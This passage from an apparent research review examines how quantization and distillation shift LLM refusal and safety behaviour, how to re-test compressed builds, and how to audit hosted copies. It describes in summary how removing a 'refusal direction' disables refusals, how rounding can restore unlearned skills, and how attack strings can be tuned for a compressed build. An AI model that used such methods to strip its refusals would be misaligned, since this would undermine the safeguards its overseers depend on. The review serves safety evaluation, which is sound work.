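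Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight, counting the shared scales, compared with 4.5 for the default build. But another build with 5 bits per weight made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more compliant, so the extra half bit can't be the whole explanation.

The overall direction of the error doesn't predict the result either. MXFP4's error in Llama was almost at right angles to the default's error, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07, yet it lowered compliance by 16.0 points, more than the default did. Presumably only a small part of each error affects refusal, and two errors can be similar in that part while differing almost everywhere else. The experiment changed all the rounded matrices together, so it doesn't show where that part is.

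Kaya warns against generalising from three small models to all 4-bit chat models. All the main tests also used the most probable token at every step, whereas people usually run chat models with some random sampling.

### The refusal direction

One natural place to look for the part that matters is the *refusal direction*, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. They compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, the direction is the difference between its averages,

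$$\mathbf{r} = \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}},$$

and the *projection* $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\|\mathbf{r}\|$ measures how far a given state lies along it. Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The direction is then (3, 4), with length 5. A state of (2, 1) has a projection of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and if rounding moves the state to (1, 1), the projection falls to 1.4.

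Removing this direction from the activations prevents a model from refusing harmful instructions, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Konig and colleagues subtracted some of it to weaken their teachers' refusals, and Kaya removed it to obtain the compliant openings. Rounding does not seem to change the direction much. *Technical Report 146*, a self-published study of six models, found a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the directions before and after quantization.

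A model that becomes more compliant should have a lower projection at the start of its reply. Kaya found this for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, where the projection fell by 0.80. It fell by 0.36 with half the rounding error and by 2.16 with twice the error, and rose by 0.13 with the error reversed. Llama's projection rose by 0.13 in the free start and fell by the same amount with the error reversed.

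But the projection also moved without a matching change in behaviour. One set of random noise lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model more compliant. In the free start, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 without a significant change in compliance. Doubling the error in Llama produced the largest drop in compliance, so the projection should have risen, but it fell by 0.33. The correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama, which was barely significant.

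The average projection may not predict how often a model refuses, because refusal works more like a threshold. If a model refuses whenever the projection is above 2, a drop of 0.8 stops the refusal when the projection starts at 2.5 but not when it starts at 5. The change in refusal rate then depends on how many prompts lie close to the threshold. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* points to the tension between a single-direction mechanism and the different reasons and styles with which models refuse.

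In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the KV cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for reuse, but not the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They attribute such losses to an overlap between the activation channels that carry refusal and those with unusually large values, which force a quantizer to use coarser steps. A similar overlap might help explain differences between weight-quantized models, but it would not explain why reversing a rounding error reverses the shift in refusals.

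### Close decisions

Several other studies from 2026 start from decision margins, which Dutta and colleagues also used to explain answer flips. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. It treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the margin $m$, so the chance that a decision flips is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

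where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half of $\sigma$ flips 31% of the time, and one with a margin of $2\sigma$ only 2.3% of the time. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips occurred at margins below $2\sigma$. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why quantization tends to amplify mistakes that agents already make at full precision.

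Noise alone explains churn but not a shift in the compliance rate. Suppose a language model narrowly complies with 100 prompts and narrowly refuses another 100, all with a margin of $0.5\sigma$. Noise flips about 31 in each group, so churn is 31% and the shift is zero. Now suppose rounding also moves every margin towards refusal by $0.5\sigma$. The model then refuses about 50 of the first group and complies with about 16 of the second. Churn rises only slightly, to 33%, but compliance falls by 17 percentage points.

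Researchers disagree about whether rounding shifts all margins by a similar amount. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found in 16 language models that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested an encoder that makes its decision in one pass and found almost no shrinkage. Instead, rounding lowered all the margins by a similar amount, which grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. The noise also increased.

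A common movement would fit Kaya's results well, because it would reverse and scale with the error. But Kaya judged whole replies and did not measure margins. Razan and Shivam (2026) measured margins at the first token. According to Kaya, they found that real 4-bit errors flipped more refusals than expected from random noise of the same kind, and that the refusals that flipped were those with the narrowest margins.

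### Recognising danger and acting on it

A model could refuse less because it no longer recognises dangerous requests, or because it recognises them but complies anyway. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition separately. Just before a model writes its first token, their method estimates which words its internal state makes available for the reply, and counts those related to danger or refusal and those related to compliance. They calculated the chance that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the count doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

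Researchers tested six models on 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. Rounding to 8 bits changed the danger score by at most 0.011. The table shows four of the models at full precision and at 4 bits.

| Model | Danger score | Compliance score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
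| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

In the two larger ordinary Qwen models, 4-bit rounding barely affected the danger score but raised the compliance score on dangerous prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this growing tendency to comply the main vulnerability of quantized models. But none of the three ordinary models gave more harmful answers, so, as with the refusal direction, an internal measure changed without the expected change in behaviour. The compliance score also includes words from polite refusals that offer an alternative, so part of the increase could reflect a change in how the models refuse.

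After 4-bit rounding, the model with its refusal direction removed regained some of its danger score. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the precise edit that had disabled the model's refusals, much as it can erase unlearning. The behavioural evidence for this is weak, because the model gave only nine fewer harmful answers, and 8-bit rounding alone increased another model's total by nine.

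### Rare requests and rounded weights

Llama refused more often after 4-bit rounding, with both the default method and MXFP4. If compression removed refusal because models rarely need it, Llama should have refused less. The default method also uses no calibration data, so nothing in it indicates which behaviours are rare. Reversing the rounding errors left their size and the rarity of harmful requests unchanged, but the estimated shifts in refusal changed direction.

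*QuantiBias* (2026) also found a pattern that rarity doesn't explain. As precision fell, the models it tested kept refusing but expressed more bias in open-ended answers, even though few ordinary requests call for a refusal and stereotypes can come up in many ordinary conversations. *QuantiBias* attributes the difference to margins, because developers train models directly to refuse but rarely train them directly not to volunteer a stereotype. Rarity might still matter indirectly if behaviours that seldom appear in training end up with narrow margins.

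Calibrated methods could in principle lose refusals that are missing from their calibration sample. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds used 128 passages of 512 tokens from the software's default text, which probably included few harmful requests. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, though slightly less so than rounding without calibration data did, and GPTQ made Llama refuse more. A better test would calibrate the same model with and without harmful requests and their refusals, using several samples of each kind to separate the effect of the content from the chance effects of a single rounding error.

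## Safety evaluations of full models and the versions that are served

A safety evaluation applies to the weights and software that the evaluators ran. According to *QuantiBias*, developers usually evaluate a model at full precision and then deploy a copy that is often 3 to 14 times smaller. Whether the result holds for that copy depends partly on the kind of result. If the full model lacks a dangerous skill, a quantized or pruned copy probably lacks it too, because compression rarely adds skills. The main exception is a skill that developers removed by unlearning, which 4-bit rounding can bring back. Results that rely on refusal are less secure, because the model still has the skill and Kaya's experiments suggest that the exact pattern of rounding errors can make it refuse more or less often.

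### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

People who make compressed builds normally check that the model still writes well and answers questions correctly. These checks catch a loss of safety only if quality falls too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether they can stand in for safety tests, using 45 compressed builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Each build got the same quality tests and harmful requests as a baseline version of its model, usually at full precision. One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

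Q8_0 to Q2_K are llama.cpp formats, ranging from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. The third column gives the number of builds whose quality stayed close to the baseline while refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points. The last column gives the largest change in refusals when a language model judged the replies.

| Format | Builds | Quality held, refusals fell | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusals |
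|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Ten builds would therefore have passed a quality check despite refusing much less often. The worst was the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusals fell by 68 points on Kadadekar's direct measure while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. All ten builds stayed in the same category when a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled the replies.

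Rounding a one-billion-weight model to 4 bits shouldn't make it write noticeably better, so the rise in BERTScore suggests that something else may have differed between this build and its baseline, such as the software or the prompt format. If so, the same difference could explain some of the lost refusals. Counting refusal phrases can also give a very different refusal rate from the judge's. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, the two rates differed by 65 points, far more than any change the judge found in that format.

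Kadadekar also calculated how each quality score varied with each safety score across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairs of scores, the relationship was positive in some models and negative in others. But if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would agree in direction for only about one pair in 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would split by chance. The result is a good reason not to rely on quality scores to judge safety, but it doesn't establish that the relationship reverses between models.

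Von Rad and colleagues found a similar mismatch with other methods. Their safety score averages a model's resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound alarming, all relative to the original model. The table compares this score with the share of knowledge each version retained, in per cent.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge | Safety | Qwen-2.5-7B: knowledge | Safety |
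|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

Pruning damaged Llama's knowledge more than Qwen's, yet only Qwen became less safe. GPTQ barely affected either model's knowledge but made both less safe. Across all 17 combinations of method and model, including the distilled ones, the rank correlation between retained performance and safety was −0.04. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.45. A moderate relationship is therefore possible, but it would be too weak to justify skipping a safety test.

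The safety score averages three measures, so a gain on one can offset losses on the others. Suppose a compressed model resists jailbreaks 90% as well as the original and refuses misuse 80% as often, but answers 30% more of the harmless requests. Its score is (90 + 80 + 130) / 3 = 100, although it has become easier to misuse. Pruned Llama's score of about 100 could therefore mean that nothing changed or that opposite changes cancelled out.

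### Requests for help with deception

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts from each of four sets. One set, DeceptionBench, measured how often the model complied with requests that involved deceiving someone, a behaviour closer to the one that motivated the speed-prior proposal. Another language model judged the replies. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with other harmful requests | Followed clear instructions | Fulfilled everyday requests |
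|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 42.7 | 14.7 | 83.3 | 66.0 |
| 8 bits | 47.0 | 13.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 45.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 | 62.3 |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 53.7 | 19.0 | 82.3 | 57.7 |

After plain 4-bit rounding, the model complied with 33 more of the 300 deceptive requests, which is unlikely to be chance. It fulfilled fewer everyday requests than before, so it hadn't become more compliant in general. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that DeceptionBench is more sensitive because its requests are subtle and often morally grey, whereas the other harmful requests are severe violations. This fits the explanation based on margins, because a model that complies with 43% of a set of requests is probably close to the threshold between complying and refusing on many of them.

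The AWQ build complied with fewer of the other harmful requests than the original, but it also followed fewer clear instructions, so some of its apparent gain in safety may come from a loss of ability.

These results concern compliance with a user's request, not a model deceiving people for its own reasons. Writing a misleading message may take no more computation than writing an honest one. The 4-bit model could evidently still write one, but this is weak evidence about whether compression would disrupt a long deceptive plan.

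The same kind of test on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a result that is hard to interpret. The model complied with 57% of harmful requests at full precision and 78% after plain 4-bit rounding. But Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the 4-bit replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% at full precision. When asked for an insult, for example, the 4-bit model repeated that it was not "insinuating" anyone. A judge could easily count such a reply as compliance, just as Wei and colleagues' grading counted nonsense as compliance.

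### Why the audits disagree

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* by Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) is the largest audit by number of versions tested. They used six methods to make 66 quantized versions of four models, and tested them on four safety benchmarks. One benchmark was a new set of 1,067 questions, for which people judged 4,268 answers. No method was consistently the safest. AWQ was among the best at 4 bits, but other methods did better at 2 bits.

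Two of the six methods used *quantization-aware training*, in which the model continues to learn while its weights are rounded. Kharinaev and colleagues found that these versions behaved less safely. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with the largest safety losses in models quantized without further training.

The training data could explain this. Additional training can repair some of the damage from rounding, but Wei and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals. Whether the retrained model is safer than one that was only rounded may depend on whether its training examples include refusals. The two audits also tested different models, and rebuilding the compressed versions with different calibration text could change a ranking based on one build per method.

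AWQ's results vary just as much between audits. It did well in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues and kept 93–98% of safety in the one by von Rad and colleagues, but Kadadekar rejected four of five AWQ builds. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's build refused direct harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than its baseline, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original model. Since the requests, the builds and the scoring all differed, we can't tell which caused the disagreement.

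The results for Qwen3-4B are easier to compare, because three groups measured compliance after 4-bit rounding:

| Test | Full precision | 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosvirnin and colleagues, 313 dangerous prompts | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Kaya, 400 jailbreaks | – | – | +3.8 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, 300 harmful requests | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues, 426 harmful requests, other judge | 35.9% | 44.1% | +8.2 |
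| Agnihotri and colleagues, 300 deceptive requests | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11.0 |

The third and fourth rows use requests from the same benchmark, but one judge labelled more than twice as many replies harmful as the other. Where we know the starting rate, the change is also larger when that rate is higher. If a model refuses almost everything in a test, few of its decisions are close enough for rounding to reverse. A test of obviously harmful requests can therefore show no change in a build that has become less safe on harder ones. This may be why *QuantiBias* found that a 27-billion-weight Qwen model refused 98% of direct harmful requests at every level of quantization, even at about one bit per weight, though larger models may also be less affected by rounding.

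Labels such as "4-bit" are also imprecise. *QuantiBias* measured the stored files and found that one build labeled 2-bit used 2.8 bits per weight on average, because it kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Different software can also run the same stored weights at different precisions. Two audits of "4-bit Qwen" may therefore have tested models with quite different rounding errors.

### Changes that averages and English tests miss

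A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested three models on 12,148 questions about social groups, at five levels of precision and with five random seeds. Many of the questions lack the information needed to answer them, and for those the unbiased choice is "unknown". After being rounded to 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias, a change largely invisible in the aggregate scores.

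Multiple-choice tests may also miss bias that appears in a model's open-ended answers. The Qwen model in *QuantiBias* chose the unbiased option about 97% of the time, yet an independent judge found a stereotype in roughly a quarter of its open-ended answers. It is uncertain whether compression made this worse. A small judge from the same model family found stereotypes in 4.2% of answers from the 4-bit build and 7.8% from the 1-bit build. The independent judge found them in 23.8% and 26.6%, with no further rise below about 3 bits. The larger problem here seems to be that the multiple-choice test missed the bias even before severe compression.

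Kadadekar tested only English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) measured safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization consistently reduced it. *QuantiBias* describes these results as worst outside English, so testing only in English may underestimate the loss of safety for people who use other languages.

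### Students are new models

A quantized build at least keeps an approximation of every original weight, but a distilled student has different weights and often a different architecture. Von Rad and colleagues measured safety in three students:

| Student | Knowledge retained | Safety | Truthfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half the layers | 92.3% | 86.4% | 71.5% | 62.0% |
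| Llama-3.1-8B, narrower layers | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.3% | 69.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone | 91.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% | 94.7% |

The students retained 81% of their teachers' safety on average, compared with 93% for the six quantized models in the same study. The Qwen student had the lowest safety score of all 17 compressed models, although it kept most of its knowledge and had the highest fairness score. Low-Rank Clone makes the student by gradually shrinking the teacher's weight matrices during training, so even a student derived directly from its teacher can lose much of its safety.

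The loss could come from the smaller network or from transfer data with few requests that should be refused. All three students were smaller than their teachers, so the results can't separate these explanations.

Safety is also harder to evaluate when developers distil a reasoning model into an existing chat model, as they sometimes do. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, began as Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and then learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Its refusals could come from either model, and the distillation could have weakened those it already had from Llama. An evaluation should therefore compare such a student with both models. Von Rad and colleagues list this student among the reasoning models they tested, but their safety comparison covers only versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

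Capability results for a full model apply less readily to a distilled student than to a quantized copy. A student that starts from another model's weights may already have knowledge that its teacher lacks. Distillation can then add the teacher's skill at using such knowledge, a combination that testing only the teacher would miss.

### Whether a hosted copy matches the published weights

An evaluation of a model's published weights may not apply to the version that people use online. Many companies host open models and charge for access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), points out that these companies have an incentive to substitute a smaller or quantized version, which costs less to run and responds faster. Customers usually see only the text that the model produces.

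Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. They send the same prompts to the hosted model and to a reference copy of the published weights, collect about ten replies to each prompt from both, and measure how alike the replies are. The similarity $k$ of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the hosted model, the distance between them is

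$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,[k(P,P')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(P,Q)].$$

The first two terms compare separate replies from the same model, and the last compares replies from different models. Suppose each reply is a single character, and the reference gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the hosted model gives each half the time. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.68, two from the hosted model with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if both models had the same probability of giving each reply. To find out whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the researchers calculate the distances they would get if both samples came from the reference.

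In the summer of 2024, they applied this test to 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies. No audit cost more than 93 cents. Eleven copies differed significantly from Meta's weights, whether those weights were run at full precision or at 16 bits. Some differed from the published model about as much as a different model would.

The test detects a difference but not its cause, which could be quantization, a watermark or a software error. It can also miss changes. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter a model's replies, and one of them, Together.ai, disclosed quantization but passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together.ai. According to the paper, no company saw the results before publication.) So neither a company's name nor a passed test is enough to establish which version of a model the company serves.

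Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the hosted model. It ranks this reply among several from the reference copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks indicates a difference.

A later audit used even shorter replies. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 hosted models, in four languages, for things like a random number or a favourite colour. Each model favours particular answers. Qwen3-Max, for instance, answered 42 every time it was asked in English for a number from 1 to 100. Bruckner compared these answer patterns across 34 pairs of companies that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs differed by more than a threshold.

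The threshold that the ten pairs exceed is the distance that separates the most similar 5% of unrelated models from the rest. This is a lower bar than Bruckner implies by describing the pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The median distance between different models was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service differed by less, at 0.39. The strongest case was Llama-3.2-3B, whose copies at two companies differed by 0.72. Bruckner lists harmless explanations, such as updated weights, approved quantization and caching.

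None of these audits measured refusals. A hosted copy that differs from the published weights could be more or less safe, and someone would have to test it to know. The audits do show that safety results for published weights can't be assumed to hold for every service that uses the model's name.

### How many prompts a re-test needs

The most efficient way to test a new build is to give it the same prompts as the evaluated model and count the labels that change. If $\psi$ is the churn (the share of labels that change) and $\delta$ the smallest net shift worth detecting, the number of prompts required is approximately

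$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For the usual 5% significance level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise of 5 percentage points in harmful compliance. If 10% of the labels change, 7.5% must change towards compliance and 2.5% towards refusal. The formula gives (0.620 + 0.263)² / 0.0025, or about 310 prompts. If 20% of the labels change, the same net shift is harder to distinguish from random changes, and the test needs about 625 prompts. Kaya's 4-bit builds had churn of 8–18.5% in the forced start, so both rates are realistic. Without pairing, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 prompts for each model.

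Almost all the changes in refusal rate that Kadadekar reports are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each build was tested on 220 harmful requests. With that many requests and 10% churn, a measured change of 2.7 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. None of the six Q4_K_M builds had a measured change of more than 2.7 points, so a large shift common to all six is unlikely, but the true shift in any one of them could still be 5 points.

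To show that a build is safe enough, the developer should also check that the confidence interval excludes the largest acceptable rise, because a test can fail to detect a larger one. With 310 prompts and 10% churn, the interval extends about 3.5 points on each side of the measured shift. A measured shift of zero would therefore rule out a 5-point rise, but a measured rise of 2 points would not.

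### What a sufficient re-test would contain

A re-test should record the file, its measured bits per weight, the software that runs it and the system prompt, so that someone else can obtain the same build. The test prompts should include both obvious requests and difficult ones near the boundary of what the model will answer. They should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, so that testers can tell better judgement from a general tendency to refuse, and cover the languages and kinds of open-ended writing that users will need.

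Running the original model again under the same conditions would show how much churn occurs without compression. People should check a sample of the judge's labels, especially where the two builds differ, and testers should count incoherent replies separately. If attackers can obtain the served build, the re-test should also include attacks designed for it, because an attack that fails on the evaluated model can still work on the served one. Agnihotri and colleagues found a string of text that slightly raised compliance in a 4-bit model while making the full-precision model more cautious.

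The usual objection to testing every build is that there are too many. Testing 45 builds with 310 prompts each takes 13,950 replies for a single type of request. A developer would also expect about two false alarms at the 5% level, and using a stricter threshold to avoid them requires about 670 prompts per build. Tests of long tasks, several languages and many kinds of harm multiply the total, and expert testers can't repeat weeks of work for every build.

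This objection is fairly weak for the automated part. Kadadekar, an independent researcher without external funding, had a second judge relabel 11,470 items, and a developer that can train a language model can afford several hundred short replies per build. The objection is stronger for repeating expert work, so it makes sense to run the most demanding evaluations on the full model and the builds with the most users, and to give every other build a paired test. A build that shifts by more than the agreed limit would then need the more demanding evaluations too.

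Kadadekar proposed a less laborious first filter that looks for changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all ten builds that had passed the quality check but lost refusals, and left 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose its features and threshold using the same builds, so it may work less well on others. The filter still requires replies to harmful requests, so it saves only the work of judging those replies.

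Developers of open models cannot control the builds that other people make, but they could publish the test prompts, the original model's labels and the judging instructions. Anyone who rounds the weights could then run the paired test before sharing the compressed model.

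## Compression aimed deliberately at unwanted behaviour

Ordinary compression objectives treat a refusal like any other output, so they don't control how compression changes the rate at which a model refuses. Re-testing the compressed model can reveal a change but doesn't control it either. Some researchers have therefore given the compression method extra information about the behaviour they want to keep or remove. When such a method succeeds, its selectivity could come from that information or from the limited budget of bits or weights, as the speed-prior proposal would suggest.

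### Restoring refusals during quantization

Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular job can weaken its refusals, especially if the training data contain harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore them during the quantization step that often follows fine-tuning.

They first examined what fine-tuning had changed in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model by generating answers directly from its intermediate layers. Before fine-tuning, nearly all answers to harmful requests were refusals from about layer 20 onwards. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful examples, fewer than 20% were refusals even at layer 30. The activations for harmful and harmless requests had also moved closer together.

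Q-realign moves them apart again. For each layer of the original aligned model, Tan and colleagues train a *probe*, a simple classifier that computes $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b$ from the layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$. The result is positive if the request looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless. They then quantize the fine-tuned model, choosing the settings $\Theta$ for each layer that minimise

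$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-y)\,\|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}-\widehat{\mathbf{W}}\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{h}}+b)}\big)\Big].$$

The label $y$ is 0 for a harmless prompt and 1 for a harmful one, and the hats mark quantized values. The first term is the usual error in the layer's output and applies only to harmless prompts. The second applies only to harmful prompts and is small when the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the second term falls from 2.13 to 0.13 as the probe's result rises from −2 to 2.

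The settings are scaling factors and the limits at which the method clips large weights. Scaling alone cancels out at full precision, and 8-bit rounding errors are small, so clipping probably accounts for much of the effect.

The calibration data are 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, with no examples of refusals. Making the model's internal state more like its old response to harmful requests was enough to restore many refusals, so fine-tuning had probably left much of the refusal mechanism in place.

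The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, and its MMLU score, after fine-tuning on general instructions. The Q-realign builds use 8 bits for weights and activations.

| Model | Harmful examples in fine-tuning | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.1 | 0.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
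| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 40.4 | 7.9 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 51.0 | 11.0 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The procedure takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On a slower professional card it takes 1.4 hours, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning. It needs only 7 GB of GPU memory because it processes one layer at a time.

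Tan and colleagues also varied the calibration data and the bit budget separately. When they reduced the share of harmful prompts in the calibration data from 75% to 50%, harmful answers from the Llama model rose from 8.7% to 15.8%. With the original calibration data, using 4 bits for weights and 16 for activations raised harmful answers to 13.6%. Using 4 bits for both cut harmful answers to 2.9%, but MMLU fell to 28%, close to guessing, and the text became less coherent. The method's selectivity therefore came from the labelled prompts and the probe, not from a tighter budget.

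Results from a rival method, PTST, suggest that compression isn't essential to restoring refusals. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when people use the model. Across five versions of Llama, it reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 12.7%, compared with 7.6% for Q-realign.

It is also hard to tell how much 8-bit rounding would have done without the probe, because Tan and colleagues describe the fine-tuned baseline as full-precision in one place and quantized in another. They measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, so some of the gain could come from a general tendency to refuse.

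### Keeping a build close to the aligned model

Q-realign needs labelled harmful prompts. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use a second model instead. They want the quantized build to stay close to the aligned chat model and away from the base model, the version before alignment training. At each position in the calibration text, their loss is

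$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}^{\text{top}}\,\|\,q^{\text{top}}\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}^{\text{diff}}\,\|\,q^{\text{diff}}\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{aligned}}$, $p_{\text{base}}$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities of the aligned model, the base model and the build. The first term moves the build's probabilities towards the aligned model's. It covers only the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the aligned model ("top"), because matching the whole vocabulary on a small sample can fit noise.

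The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the build moves away from the base model. This term covers the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most ("diff"). The two models nearly agree on most other tokens, so moving away from the base model there would also mean moving away from the aligned one. Wee and colleagues rescale the probabilities within each set to add up to 1. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the loss pushes the build away from the base model, and they set it to 0.75.

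Suppose only two tokens matter, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the aligned model 0.2 and 0.8. An exact copy of the aligned model has a loss of 0 − 0.75 × 0.83 = −0.62. A build that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.04 − 0.75 × 1.36 = −0.98, which is lower. Minimising the loss therefore exaggerates the effect of alignment, and in this example the loss falls without limit as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero.

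In practice, the method can't exaggerate much, because it adjusts only rotations and scalings that cancel out at full precision. These adjustments can influence where rounding errors fall but can't retrain the model. The narrow choice of tokens also limits exaggeration. Wee and colleagues found that without it, large values of $\alpha$ made perplexity explode.

They calibrated on 128 Wikipedia passages and used 4 bits for both weights and activations. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety. OSTQuant, the method they built on, doesn't push away from the base model.

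| Model | Base, full precision | Aligned, full precision | OSTQuant | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

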